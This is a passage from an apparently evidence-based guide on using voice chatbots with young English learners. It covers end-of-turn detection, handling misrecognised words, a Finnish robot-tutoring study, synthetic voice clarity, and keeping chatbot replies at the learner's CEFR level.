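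| Automatic detection | The software decides when the learner has finished | A pause for thought can end the turn |

With a button, a pupil can think for ten seconds mid-sentence without being interrupted. But about a third of the pupils in Delhi needed help holding one, and Shashidhara and colleagues recommend single-tap microphones for schools where pupils share devices. A school should check what ends the turn in such an app, because a single tap may only turn on the microphone, and the software may still end the turn when the pupil goes silent.

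*LLMersion* (2026) describes a low-cost home language tutor that uses hold-to-talk instead of automatic detection because hold-to-talk works more reliably with cheap microphones. Learners can also press the key to interrupt the tutor. The reliability claim is a designer's judgement rather than a test result, and no published experiment seems to have compared the three methods among children learning English.

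If the microphone stays open in class, the chatbot may also reply to speech meant for someone else. Rudaz and colleagues analysed videos of people using ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode at home while playing cards or reading the newspaper. They changed how and when they talked to each other because anything they said might set off a reply. If Camille turns to a friend and asks in French how to say "hungry", the chatbot may answer her, so two pupils sharing a tablet will probably do better with a push-to-talk button.

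### How long the system waits

Suppose a system that relies on silence waits 0.5 seconds and needs another 0.7 seconds to prepare a reply. Camille pauses for 1.5 seconds while she looks for the word "hungry":

| Time in seconds | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | Camille starts to say "My little brother is always" |
| 2.0 | She stops to look for the next word |
| 2.5 | The system has detected 0.5 seconds of silence and ends her turn |
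| 3.2 | The chatbot starts to ask "What does he always do?" |
| 3.5 | Camille says "hungry" while the chatbot is talking |

If the app ignores the microphone while the chatbot is talking, it misses "hungry". If the chatbot stops as soon as it detects speech, it treats "hungry" as a separate turn and may reply "Are you hungry?" The recogniser has then transcribed all six words correctly, so the word error rate is 0%, but the conversation has still gone wrong.

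With a 2-second wait, Camille could finish her sentence, but the chatbot would start each reply 2.7 seconds after the end of her turn instead of 1.2. Over 40 turns, that adds a minute of silence. This seems acceptable for a beginner in a ten-minute session, though a fluent speaker would find the chatbot slow. Developers who use OpenAI's Realtime API can change this wait, as Rudaz and colleagues point out, but a school may have to ask the app's maker to do it.

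Waiting half a second before replying is too short even for fluent speakers. In six video calls between Turkish speakers, Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026, *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*) found 633 pauses after which the same person carried on talking, and 297 of them (47%) lasted longer than 0.5 seconds. A system with a fixed wait would need to wait 1.38 seconds before every reply to interrupt at most 10% of these pauses. Even then, someone who pauses three times in a turn would have only about a 73% chance (0.9³) of finishing without being interrupted, if each pause carried the same risk.

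Learners are likely to need longer pauses than native speakers. Zhang and Georgiou, in *Cross-Linguistic Perspectives on Pausing*, compared ten Chinese adults speaking English with ten native speakers. When they described pictures without preparation, the learners paused nearly twice as often and for longer, often inside a phrase or after a word like "and". The two groups differed much less when they read aloud. A school that tests a chatbot only with read sentences will probably miss problems caused by these pauses.

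*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) cites earlier research showing that speakers pause more before less common words, whether or not they are using their first language. So a chatbot that waits only briefly during a pause may well cut off the word the sentence was about.

A speech system's default settings reflect the people whose speech the maker used to choose them. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023), a paper about people who stutter, describes a system set to cut off 3% of the general population's utterances too early. The same setting could cut off a much larger share of a beginner's utterances.

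*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (Scheinberg, Kahsay and colleagues, 2026) used an even shorter wait with real learners. In the study, 78 university students of German looked for differences between pictures, once with a classmate and once with a chatbot built on OpenAI's gpt-realtime. The chatbot had an open microphone and was set to treat only 0.2 seconds of silence as the end of a turn. The researchers instructed the model to keep its turns short and give learners time to answer, but written instructions presumably don't change that setting.

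The students talked for 37% of the session with the chatbot and 48% of the session with a classmate. They took about 22 turns with the chatbot, compared with 67 with the classmate. Their turns with the chatbot were longer, at 18 words instead of 12, but they still said far less in total. Students who paused more within their turns were less satisfied with the chatbot.

The study doesn't show that the short wait caused any of this. The chatbot's long replies account for much of the difference in speaking time, and students who find German hard may pause more and also enjoy the chatbot less. The researchers didn't report how often the chatbot interrupted students. They found that students paused less within their turns with the chatbot, and interpret this as greater fluency. But when a chatbot replies during a pause, that pause no longer counts as part of the student's turn, so interruptions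 may explain part of the difference.

### Detectors that use more than silence

Newer detectors try to distinguish a pause from the end of a turn. Some use the transcript so far to estimate whether the sentence is complete. Others use the sound, because speakers tend to lengthen the last syllable of a turn and let their voice fade. *Speculative End-Turn Detector for Efficient Speech Chatbot Assistant* (2025) combines a small sound-based model on the learner's device, which detects silences, with a larger one on a server, which predicts whether the turn is over.

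A detector that uses the transcript should help Camille, because "My little brother is always" is clearly unfinished. It would help less if she said "I like football", paused and added "and tennis". Bayrak and colleagues found that pauses after a complete clause are hard to detect from the words alone. Adding their text model to a silence timer shortened the wait by only about 0.09 seconds at the same rate of interruptions.

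A detector's results can also vary a lot between languages and settings. LiveKit, which supplies tools for building voice chatbots, says one version of its multilingual detector reduced interruptions by 39%. Bayrak and colleagues tested the same version on their Turkish calls. Given one finished turn and one pause, it rated the finished turn as more likely to be over only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did better on transcripts produced by Whisper, but still worse than a model trained on Turkish.

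The kind of speech used in training matters too. Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training*, trained the same detector twice, with 10,000 recordings each time. One set came from conversations between people in American call centres, and the other consisted of single requests to a machine. These are the shares of test recordings in which each version decided too early that the speaker had finished:

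| Test recordings | Trained on conversations | Trained on single requests |
|---|---|---|
| Call-centre conversations | 19.1% | 71.5% |
| Other English conversations | 6.6% | 44.7% |

An end-of-speech detector trained on single requests has less chance to learn that people often continue after a pause, because such requests contain fewer pauses. A learner searching for words sounds more like someone in a conversation than someone asking for the weather, so it is worth asking a supplier what kind of speech its detector was trained on.

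Hardly any of these detectors have results for learners. One exception is a detector that researchers at Waseda University developed on online interviews between Japanese learners of English and an English teacher. It uses the speaker's gaze, mouth and head movements as well as speech. These visual cues improved its predictions, but a school would have to point a camera at its pupils to use them.

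*Sorting Pauses in Speech Based Dialog Systems* (2024) describes a tutoring program designed for people with limited literacy, who may pause mid-sentence to finish a thought. The program uses pairs of neighbouring words to judge whether a pause falls inside a sentence. People talked to it longer than to a version that treated every long pause as the end of the turn, and found it more human-like. This is encouraging, although longer conversations don't necessarily mean more learning.

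End-of-turn detectors may also be able to adapt to learners with little extra training data. In *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders*, Sharon, Hacioglu and Stolcke (2026) trained a detector on phone calls in one of five languages and found that it worked almost as well on the other four. A few hours of recordings in the new language removed most of the remaining difference. If finished turns sound so similar across languages, they may also sound similar in a Mandarin speaker's English. But the callers were all speaking fluently, and nobody seems to have published such a test with children who are beginners.

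For now, a button is the safer choice for beginners. A school that prefers automatic detection could ask for a wait of about two seconds, then check a few recordings for places where the pupil and the chatbot talk at once.

### What the chatbot can do when it isn't sure

If the microphone picked up nothing, the pupil may need to move closer or press the button again. If it picked up speech but the words are doubtful, the chatbot needs to check them. An app that says "I don't understand" in both cases doesn't show the pupil which problem occurred.

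In a chain, the recogniser may supply a confidence score with each word, so the app can limit its checks to words with low scores. This misses some errors, since a recogniser could easily give a high score to a mistaken "angry". Developers can handle doubtful words in several ways, but no experiments seem to have compared these methods among school-age learners.

**Showing the transcript** lets the learner catch recognition errors. *LLMersion* updates the text while the learner is still speaking, so a wrong word can appear before the chatbot replies. It helps if the learner can also correct the word before then. A six-year-old may not be able to read the transcript, and an older child may take a wrong word as proof that she said it badly. In a single-model chatbot, correcting the transcript might not change the reply.

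**Asking for confirmation** is more direct. The chatbot can ask "Did you say 'angry'?" or include its guess in the next question, as in "Your brother is always angry? Why?" Including the guess doesn't add a turn, but a shy beginner may miss the mistake or go along with it. If the chatbot checked all 40 turns in a session and had misunderstood eight, it would ask 32 unnecessary questions. It makes more sense to check only the words that its reply depends on. Yes and no buttons are safer than a spoken answer, which the recogniser could also mishear.

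**Offering choices** helps a pupil who is stuck, but the choices need to sound different. "Is he hungry or angry?" leaves Camille with the same problem. "Does he want food, or is he cross?" gives the recogniser a better chance, and pictures she can tap avoid the problem. Younger children may need an example answer instead, as the Singapore team suggested. Choices give less practice, since the pupil picks an answer instead of making a sentence.

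**Letting learners type** works well for names, which the recogniser is likely to get wrong again. The app can then add the name to its list of expected words, if it has one. Beginners may misspell words, but a language model can usually work out that "hungri" means "hungry".

**Accepting the first language** lets pupils keep talking when they don't know an English word. Shashidhara and colleagues recommend short help in the first language at the point where the conversation breaks down, with an option to turn it off. *LLMersion* explains grammar corrections in the learner's first language but continues the conversation in the language they are learning. Pupils may rely too much on their first language, as the Korean university students tended to when their AI partner understood Korean.

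**Moving on after two tries** stops the pupil from repeating a word that the recogniser can't handle. If a cough spoiled the first attempt, a second will probably work. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being recognised, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% after two tries and 88% after three. But when accent is the cause, the fifth attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. After two failed tries, the chatbot should ask for different words or change the subject.

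Learners also need a way to deal with replies they don't understand. Duolingo tells learners they can ask Lily, its Video Call character, to repeat herself or slow down, or say "What? I don't understand." Beginners may need to learn those phrases before their first call.

### One failed exchange and a better version

Suppose the chatbot waits long enough for Camille to finish saying "My little brother is always hungry," but the recogniser writes "angry" instead of "hungry." The chatbot asks what makes him so angry. Camille says "No, hungry," which the recogniser transcribes as "No, angry." The chatbot says it is sorry to hear that and asks whether he shouts at her. She says "hungry" again, more loudly, and the chatbot asks whether she is angry too. Camille says "Yes" and waits for the session to end.

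A better chatbot can use the same recogniser. It asks, "Your little brother is always angry?" Camille says, "No, hungry," and the transcript again reads "No, angry." She has just rejected that word, which suggests that the recogniser keeps mishearing her. The chatbot says, "Sorry, I missed that word. Can you say it another way?" instead of asking her to repeat it, and the app shows buttons for typing and for French. Camille says, "He eats all the time." The chatbot replies, "Ah, he's always hungry! What does he like to eat?"

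Camille has now made a second, different sentence, and the chatbot has taken the blame for the misunderstanding. She also hears the word she wanted in a correct sentence. In a chain, a developer can ask for this behaviour in the language model's instructions, roughly as follows:

- If the learner rejects a word and the same word appears again, treat it as a recognition error.
- Say that you missed the word, not that the learner said it wrongly.
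- Ask for different words, and never ask for the same word more than twice.
- If that fails, offer typing or a new topic.

The Delhi study showed that language models don't always follow instructions, so someone should test these ones. A teacher can do this in a few minutes by saying "angry" on purpose, rejecting it, and saying "angry" again.

### A robot and a teacher in Finland

Jakonen, Duran and Peltonen (2025), in *Situated L2 pronunciation instruction during small-group robot-assisted language learning activities*, show what a teacher can add. They used 14 hours of video recorded in 2019 at four Swedish-speaking schools in rural Finland. The 111 pupils, aged 10 to 13, practised English words in groups of two to four with a small humanoid robot called NAO6. A visiting teacher who already knew the robot ran the 15- to 20-minute sessions in a separate room.

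The robot said a word such as "sister", and a pupil repeated it. If the robot recognised the word, it usually said it again, beeped or flashed its eyes. If it detected speech but did not recognise the word, it nodded or shifted its body. The researchers collected 40 episodes in which the teacher or a pupil treated pronunciation as a possible reason for the trouble, and analysed five in detail.

The teacher used the robot's nod to decide what to do. When the robot didn't nod, she assumed it hadn't detected the pupil and asked the child to come closer or speak up. Once it had nodded, she worked on pronunciation. One boy pronounced "aunt" like "and", so she told him in Swedish that there was "a little T" at the end. Two classmates then said the word with a clear *t*, and he copied them. The robot still rejected his next two attempts before accepting the third.

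Here a failed recognition led to useful teaching, because the boy really was saying a different word. The nod didn't show him what was wrong, but the teacher did. She avoided technical terms and often just said the word herself. With "cousin", she nodded on the first syllable to show where the stress belongs.

The same robot also rejected good answers. The girl practising "cousin" said it almost correctly the first time, but the robot only nodded. She then tried something close to the Swedish *kusin*, which was further from the English. After the teacher modelled the word, she went back to roughly her first version. The robot rejected it once more and then accepted it, though nothing about her pronunciation explains why the last attempt succeeded.

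Another pupil needed twelve attempts before the robot accepted "sister". He kept stressing the second syllable, and the teacher corrected him and encouraged him to keep trying. His stress was still wrong when the robot accepted the word, so neither its approval nor its rejections were a reliable guide to his pronunciation.

The hardest case was a girl who didn't recognise the word "aunt" when the robot said it. A classmate tried to help by pronouncing it as it is spelled, and the girl copied that. The teacher sorted out the confusion, and the girl then said the word much as the robot did, five times, louder each time. The robot nodded each time. The teacher told the group that the robot could detect that she was speaking but couldn't understand her, and moved on to the next word.

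Blaming the robot was fair, and it probably spared the girl some embarrassment, because two classmates had laughed at her earlier attempts. A chatbot used alone would not have given her that explanation unless someone had designed it to.

Newer chatbots should get stuck less often, because speech recognition has improved since 2019 and an ordinary sentence gives a recogniser more context than a single word does. The study follows one teacher and one robot, and the researchers picked episodes that involved pronunciation, so it can't show how often a failure leads to good teaching. The pupils changed their pronunciation on the spot, but nobody tested whether they remembered it later.

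### Can a breakdown help someone learn?

Many language teachers think misunderstandings can be useful. Shashidhara and colleagues summarise the argument, which researchers call "negotiation of meaning". When a listener doesn't understand, the learner asks what the problem is, or hears the listener rephrase the sentence, and tries again. Having to produce a clearer version makes learners notice gaps in their English that they could ignore while listening. On this view, a chatbot that understood everything would remove a reason to improve.

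The boy who said "and" for "aunt" fits this account well. But the account depends on the listener being right that something was unclear. The girl practising "cousin" was intelligible, and the robot's nod led her to replace a good pronunciation with a worse one. If a recogniser often rejects clear speech, pupils will search for mistakes they haven't made.

After a misunderstanding, "Can you say it another way?" is a more useful prompt than "Say it again", which suggests that the pronunciation was wrong but gives no clue about what to change. Rephrasing makes the learner find new words, which is useful practice even if the speech recognition was at fault. Camille benefits from coming up with "He eats all the time" even though her "hungry" was clear enough for her teacher.

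When the chatbot misrecognises a pupil's speech, a teacher who understood the pupil can say so and suggest different words or moving to the next question. If the teacher didn't understand either, it is worth working on the sound. Without a teacher, the chatbot shouldn't offer pronunciation advice based on a wrong transcript.

### Working alone, in pairs or with a class

Schools must also decide whether pupils talk to the chatbot alone. *Navigating elementary EFL speaking skills with generative AI chatbots* (2024) tested this with 85 primary pupils in Taiwan and a chatbot called CoolE Bot. The researchers randomly assigned the pupils to use the chatbot alone, use it in pairs, or work with teachers and classmates instead. The summer programme lasted three weeks, with 45 minutes of chatbot practice a day, and every group had worksheets.

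Pupils who used a chatbot, either alone or in pairs, scored higher on a speaking test afterwards than the group without a chatbot. The two chatbot groups did not differ significantly. In interviews, the paired pupils described solving language problems together, which is useful when a recogniser makes an error. A partner can point out that it misheard a word as "angry" without waiting for the teacher.

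The lack of a difference doesn't prove that pairs learn as much. With about 28 pupils in each group, the test would reliably detect only a gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is large for a teaching method. Still, a school with too few tablets for everyone has no strong reason from this result to avoid pairs. The chatbot groups also followed a structured programme, so the results are weak evidence about pupils left to chat freely.

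A Korean trial of a voice chatbot called Ellie involved 314 learners aged 10 to 15. But even a large trial can't help a school decide whether pupils should work alone, in pairs or with a teacher unless it assigns different pupils to different arrangements.

In *Experiences of Speaking with Conversational AI in Language Education*, a University of Gothenburg thesis, Ericsson (2023) followed lower-secondary pupils in Sweden as they talked to on-screen characters in two speaking-practice systems. Most of the findings are positive, and pupils felt safe and gained confidence in both short-term and longer use. Some lost interest when the conversation broke down, but others did so because the topics were too easy or had little to do with their lives, which better recognition alone wouldn't have fixed.

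The thesis relies on system data, questionnaires, pupils' digital logbooks and interviews, so it gives better evidence of how pupils felt than of how much they learned. Ericsson sees the teacher as a guide who responds to pupils' different reactions. Some pupils related to the characters socially, while others saw them as expressionless machines, so a chatbot that one pupil enjoys may not suit another.

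### Headsets, noise and privacy

A headset microphone sits close to the pupil's mouth, so it picks up less of what the neighbours are saying. Headphones also keep the chatbot's voice out of the microphone, where the system might mistake it for the pupil's. Before buying thirty headsets, a school can borrow two and have the same pupils say the same sentences with and without them while the rest of the class is talking.

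Pairs need a different setup, since one headset serves only one child. They can use the tablet's speaker in a quieter corner, with a button to keep their discussion out of the conversation with the chatbot. If the room is too loud for that, they can do something else. Duolingo lets learners skip a call in a noisy place and return to it later, and a teacher can similarly have half the class write while the other half speaks.

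Spreading pupils out reduces noise and makes failed attempts less public. In the Finnish group, failed attempts could draw laughter, although classmates also helped. Teachers can easily try letting pupils choose a partner or work alone.

An open microphone raises another privacy problem, because it can record classmates who aren't using the chatbot and whose parents may not have agreed to it. Having pupils hold a button while they speak limits recording to those moments. The teacher should also tell pupils not to give the chatbot their full names, addresses or details about other people, which is easy to forget with a topic like "my best friend".

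### A supervised first session

Pupils in the Finnish study didn't know at first what the robot's nod meant, and an adult in the room can clear up that kind of confusion quickly. A first session of about 20 minutes could run like this:

1. **Check the sound.** Each pupil says one easy sentence and looks at the transcript. The teacher fixes the microphone, button or language setting before anyone starts a conversation.
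2. **Let the chatbot mishear the teacher.** The teacher says some unusual names until the recogniser gets one wrong, so that pupils see it happen to an adult.
3. **Practise a few phrases.** "No, I said…", "Can you say that again?" and "Slower, please" are enough for beginners.
4. **Agree on two tries.** After that, pupils use different words, type the word or change the subject.
5. **Talk for five minutes.** The teacher walks around and asks any pupil who has gone quiet what happened. The pupil may not have understood the question, which a better recogniser won't fix.
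6. **Write one line in a logbook.** Pupils note whether the chatbot understood them, in their first language if they like.

The teacher can then compare the logbooks with a few transcripts and recordings. If a pupil writes that the chatbot never understands her but her recording is clear, she should try another app or practise with a person before the next session.

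## Choosing and adjusting the synthetic voice

A learner can fail to understand a chatbot because of how a reply sounds or because of the words in it, and it helps to deal with these separately. If the chatbot asks Camille "What does he like to eat?" too quickly, a slower voice may help, but she is unlikely to understand "Does his appetite ever cause problems at mealtimes?" in any voice. In Delhi the voice was fast and the sentences were hard, so it is unclear which gave the pupils more trouble.

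### How well learners understand synthetic voices

Alves (2017), in *Synthetic voices in the foreign language context*, tested how well 29 Brazilian learners of English understood a human voice and a synthetic one. The learners answered questions about stories, wrote down sentences, and listened for the past-tense *-ed* ending, which is easy to miss in a word like "walked". They did about equally well with both voices on all three tasks, although they found the synthetic one less natural.

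In *Evaluation of Speech Recognition, Text-to-Speech, and Generative Text Artificial Intelligence*, Young (2024) got a similar result with 60 university students and WaveNet, a Google voice technology. The students didn't know which recordings came from software.

| Measure | Human speaker | WaveNet |
|---|---|---|
| Words written down wrongly | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Ease of understanding, out of 6 | 5.69 | 5.65 |
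| Naturalness, out of 6 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

The largest comparison comes from ETS, the company behind the TOEFL exam. Choi and Zu (2022), in *The Impact of Using Synthetically Generated Listening Stimuli on Test-Taker Performance*, compared 653 test takers' answers to two versions of the same 13 listening questions, one recorded by voice actors and the other produced by software. Performance was very similar on the two versions.

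These listeners were not much like Camille. Young's students had been learning English for 13 years on average. The recordings were scripted, whereas a chatbot generates its replies as it goes, and a classroom is noisier than most experiments. *See what I'm saying?* (Wu, Rough and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which non-native listeners had more trouble with synthetic speech than native listeners did, particularly in noise.

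Synthetic voices now sound more natural, and some may be clearer than human ones. Neuroscience News reports an experiment with cloned voices, which are synthetic copies of particular people's voices. In background noise, listeners understood the clones up to 13.4% better than the people they copied. This result is encouraging for classrooms but may not carry over to learners, who also have to deal with unfamiliar words and sounds.

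Evidence on younger learners is particularly thin. *Exploring AI-Generated Speech in Language Assessment* (Weiss, 2025) describes a plan by Sanshiroh Ogawa, a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, to survey more than 400 Japanese takers of TOEFL Junior. Ogawa wanted to know whether they could tell AI voices from human ones and whether the voice changed their results, and also asked whether voices that work in tests for adults might disadvantage young learners. The studies above don't provide evidence on this last question.

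A school therefore has no strong reason to insist on human recordings, but it can't assume that its youngest beginners will understand every voice in an app's menu.

### Making some words longer

Tuttösi, a speech researcher, and colleagues tested whether slowing the voice down helps learners, using pairs of English words that differ in one vowel, such as "peel" and "pill" or "fool" and "full". The first vowel in each pair, which linguists call tense, is normally longer than the second, which they call lax, and also differs in quality. French doesn't have this contrast, so French speakers often struggle to hear the difference in quality and rely on length instead.

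Tuttösi, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *You Sound a Little Tense*, recruited 56 adults online whose first language was French. Each trial went as follows:

1. The listener saw a sentence with a gap, such as "The word ___ was what she was trying to write."
2. The listener played the complete sentence once, in a synthetic voice.
3. The listener chose the missing word from four options, typically the right word, its partner, another similar word and an unrelated one.
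4. The listener rated the voice out of 10 for qualities such as naturalness, intelligibility and respectfulness.

The sentences gave no clue to the answer, since either word of the pair would fit. The researchers produced them in four ways:

- **Ordinary:** a normal conversational speed.
- **Whole sentence slowed:** every word lasted 1.6 times as long.
- **All test words lengthened:** only the words under test lasted 1.6 times as long.
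- **Clarity mode:** only test words with a long vowel, such as "peel", lasted 1.6 times as long. Words like "pill" stayed short.

In sentences with one gap, clarity mode treats "peel" like the version that lengthens all test words, and "pill" like the ordinary version. Three rows are therefore enough to show the error rates:

| Treatment | Errors on words like "peel" | Errors on words like "pill" |
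|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed | 60.2% | 16.9% |
| Test word lengthened | 29.5% | 28.9% |
| Whole sentence slowed | 37.6% | 29.7% |

At ordinary speed, listeners got "peel" words wrong more often than if they had guessed between the two words of the pair, because they tended to hear "pill". Lengthening these words halved the errors. But lengthening "pill" words removed the cue that the vowel was short, and errors rose by 12 points. Clarity mode has the better figure in each column, 29.5% and 16.9%.

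Slowing the whole sentence reduced errors on average, but it made some words harder to recognise. If the two types of word are equally common, the average error rate is about 39% at ordinary speed, 34% with the slowed sentence and 23% in clarity mode. For sentences with two gaps, such as "The sign mentioned sin, but the person said scene," the error rates were 24.3% at ordinary speed, 19.8% with the slowed sentence, 24.4% with every test word lengthened and 15.2% in clarity mode.

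The same team ran further statistical tests on these 56 listeners in *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing*. The increase in errors on "pill" words with the slowed sentence was unlikely to be chance. The evidence for clarity mode's advantage over the slowed sentence on "peel" words (29.5% against 37.6%) was borderline.

Listeners rated the slowed sentences lowest on some measures. In sentences with one gap, the slowed voice scored about 4.2 out of 10 for naturalness, compared with 7.1 at ordinary speed, and about 5.7 for respectfulness, compared with 6.6. In sentences with two gaps, it seemed hardly less respectful than the ordinary voice (6.5 against 6.7), so the loss of naturalness is the firmer finding.

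The listeners also misjudged how well they had understood. They rated lengthened "pill" words 8.2 out of 10 for intelligibility and ordinary ones 7.6, although they made far more mistakes on the lengthened ones. A teacher who asks a class which voice was clearer may therefore choose the wrong one.

Speech recognition software was also a poor guide to how well people understood the voice. On a larger set of similar sentences, Whisper made the most errors on test words in clarity mode (24.5%) and the fewest when the whole sentence was slow (19.4%), whereas people did best in clarity mode. Developers often use a recogniser to check whether synthetic speech is clear, but a supplier's claim that a recogniser transcribed its voice almost perfectly is weak evidence that learners will understand it.

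### What the vowel experiment means for a school

These 56 adults had an average age of 35, and 49 of them rated their own English proficiency at 4 or 5 out of 5. An eleven-year-old beginner may not know half the words in the test, and changing the timing can't help her with a word she has never met. The listeners also chose their answers from a list, which is easier than picking an unexpected word out of a conversation.

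However, real conversations usually give more clues. A learner who hears "The sheep are eating grass" is unlikely to think of ships, so these vowels cause less trouble in a lesson than the 60% error rate suggests. The vowels matter more in short questions about single words, which are common in exercises for beginners.

For other first languages, the evidence is promising but limited. In the later paper, the team tested ten Mandarin speakers and ten Japanese speakers on "I heard them say" followed by a single word. They sped up the early part of the sentence and slowed the part around the final word, or did the reverse. Among 25 French speakers, one pattern raised correct answers for "peel" from 77% to 98%, and the other lowered them to 43%. The Mandarin and Japanese speakers showed similar trends. The paper has no results for Spanish, Arabic or Hindi speakers, and Tuttösi and colleagues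 note that some people use length as a cue much more than others.

Timing can also matter to fluent speakers when listening is hard. Native English speakers hardly responded to these timing changes in clear recordings, but they did when the recordings had added distortion, echo and crowd noise. A classroom full of talking pupils is closer to the noisy recordings.

Few schools will find a clarity mode in an app's settings. The researchers released theirs as a free addition to Matcha-TTS, an open text-to-speech program, and a developer using it flags the difficult words with exclamation marks. A teacher is more likely to have a speed control that slows everything equally. Making speech last 1.6 times as long is like lowering that control from 1.0 to about 0.6, a large change. Lowering it only to 0.9 or 0.8 might avoid some of the unnatural sound, but the experiment didn't test this.

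### How the wording affects listening

The wording of a reply also affects how hard it is to follow by ear. Hjuler, Tran and Sitbon (2026) tested this in *Listenability of Synthetic Speech* with 47 adults, 30 of them native English speakers. The listeners heard 16 short recordings on four topics, including cramp and the Hubble Ultra-Deep Field, an image of distant galaxies. Google's text-to-speech software read all of them with Australian accents.

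The texts came from transcripts of radio phone-ins, Wikipedia, the Simple English edition of Wikipedia, and GPT-4o mini, which the researchers had told to be "as listenable as possible". After each recording, listeners rated how much effort it took to listen and answered three questions about the recording.

| Source of the text | Words per sentence | US school grade | Effort, 1 to 100 | Recall score, out of 100 |
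|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio phone-ins | 40.7 | not scored | 62.9 | 78.7 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 13.1 | 10.0 | 28.9 | 82.3 |
| Wikipedia | 19.7 | 14.4 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9 | 11.9 | 25.2 | 88.7 |

The radio transcripts took more than twice as much effort as anything else, but they were also much longer, averaging 155 words compared with 55 to 75 for the other texts. They also had several speakers and run-on sentences that the software couldn't read well. The result is a good reason for chatbots to avoid long, rambling replies, but it doesn't show that a short, casual reply would be hard to follow.

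A group of mostly native-speaking adults found text from GPT-4o mini as easy to listen to as text from Wikipedia. But it scored at about the 12th US grade, the same level as the replies that the model wrote for the pupils in Delhi, which were far too hard for them. The adults also found Simple English Wikipedia no easier than the ordinary kind, but shorter sentences may still help beginners. When a supplier says that people found its chatbot easy to follow, a school should ask who those people were.

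### Why "use simple English" may not work

In Delhi, telling the language model to write for a beginner didn't keep its replies easy enough, perhaps because the rest of the conversation also influences the model.

Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retcon*, measured this at Google. They gave a Gemini model conversations between a learner and a teacher, and asked it to write the next reply at a particular CEFR level from A1 to C2. A separate program estimated the level of the result. The researchers counted each step on the scale, such as A1 to A2, as one unit, and averaged the squares of the misses:

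$$\text{error} = \text{average of } (\text{level requested} - \text{level produced})^2$$

With plain instructions, the error was 1.62. Its square root is about 1.3, so the model typically missed the target by more than one level. A reply meant for an A1 learner could easily be at A2 or B1.

The researchers then had software insert a label before each earlier turn in the conversation, giving its level. The model's input now showed that one turn was at B1 and another at A2, and that the next should be at A1. This change alone reduced the error to 0.82, and adding a few labelled example conversations reduced it to 0.54, about three-quarters of a level. The test used one model and ten conversations. The program that measured the levels also makes mistakes, which may account for some of the remaining error.

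A model that starts at the right language level may not stay there. Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, had small language models play both tutor and student in long Spanish conversations. Instructions could influence the tutor's level but could not reliably control it throughout a long conversation. A teacher who reads only the first two replies could easily miss the change in level.

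In *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning* (Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2025), six university students of Japanese, mostly beginners, talked to four versions of a voice chatbot. After each reply, they highlighted the words they hadn't understood. The students could understand 39.4% of the replies when the researchers relied on a simple instruction, and 83.3% with the best method.

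Each time the model is about to choose a word, that method uses a small extra program to estimate how difficult the sentence is becoming and make easier continuations more likely. The developer needs access to the probabilities of the model's possible next words, so the researchers could use the method with Qwen, which anyone can download, but not with GPT-4. Each version had only about 36 replies to judge, so the percentages are rough.

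Another option is to train the model itself. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation*, did this for Chinese schools, dividing pupils into four levels from early primary to senior high school. The youngest group knows only about 600 English words. The researchers counted a violation when the model used words above the pupil's level, apart from names and words that had already come up in the conversation. These are the results for a small Qwen model:

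| Method | Vocabulary violations | Quality, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No special measures | 41.7% | 4.06 |
| Detailed instructions | 45.4% | 4.15 |
| Blocking words above the level | 9.4% | 4.00 |
| The researchers' training method | 9.4% | 4.30 |

Detailed instructions didn't reduce violations at all. With a Llama model, training cut them from 55.3% to 6.8%. Blocking words worked as well as training but made the conversations slightly worse, presumably because the model sometimes needed a word it wasn't allowed to use. The training also had to reward variety, since models trained only to score well tended to give nearly the same reply every time, which might bore pupils.

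These were fairly small models, and larger ones may follow instructions more closely.

### Checking the level of replies

An app can check each reply before the learner hears it. *Towards Reducing Foreign Language Anxiety Using Level-Appropriate Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that splits a reply into sentences and estimates the CEFR level of each. It then works out a score:

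$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{sentences at or below the learner's level} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{sentences one level above})}{\text{all sentences}}$$

If the score is below 0.66, a language model suggests how to simplify the reply, and the chatbot tries again. For example, if the target is A1 and a reply has one sentence each at A1, A2 and B1, the score is (1 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.5, so the reply needs rewriting.

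A weakness of this method is that it treats every sentence as equally important. If the chatbot says "I like pizza. It is hot. Which dishes would your brother recommend to a visitor?", two of the three sentences are easy, so the score is 0.67. The reply passes, although the question is the one sentence Camille has to understand. A sensible fix would be to require every question to be at or below the learner's level.

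Jin and colleagues use a simpler measure, the token miss rate, which is the share of words in a reply that are above the learner's level. In "Does your brother often experience hunger before dinner?", a beginner might not know "experience" or "hunger", which is two words out of eight, or 25%. The measure agreed well with the students' own judgements, and a teacher can work it out by hand with the class's vocabulary list.

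Ten replies from near the end of a few conversations, where drift is most likely, are enough for a teacher's first check. For each reply, the teacher can count the sentences, the words in the longest sentence and the words the class hasn't learned. If any count is too high, the chatbot's instructions may need countable limits. "Use at most two sentences of eight words each, and ask one question" is easier to check than "speak simply".

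### Captions, replay and slower speech

*Grammar Control in Dialogue Response Generation for Language Learning Chatbots* (2025) reproduces the CEFR's description of spoken interaction, in which communication at beginner level (A1) depends entirely on slower repetition, rephrasing and repair. A chatbot for beginners should therefore offer all of these, ideally as buttons, because a pupil who missed the question may not know how to ask for it again. Replaying the sentence at the same speed is a good first step, since the pupil may not have been ready. If that fails, a slightly slower version is worth trying, and then an easier sentence.

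Captions help learners who read better than they listen. Wu and colleagues had 16 Mandarin speakers and 16 native English speakers use Google Assistant on a phone, which showed text, and on a smart speaker, which didn't. Ten of the Mandarin speakers preferred the phone and four preferred the smart speaker, while 12 of the English speakers preferred the smart speaker. One Mandarin speaker said that "reading is much easier than listening."

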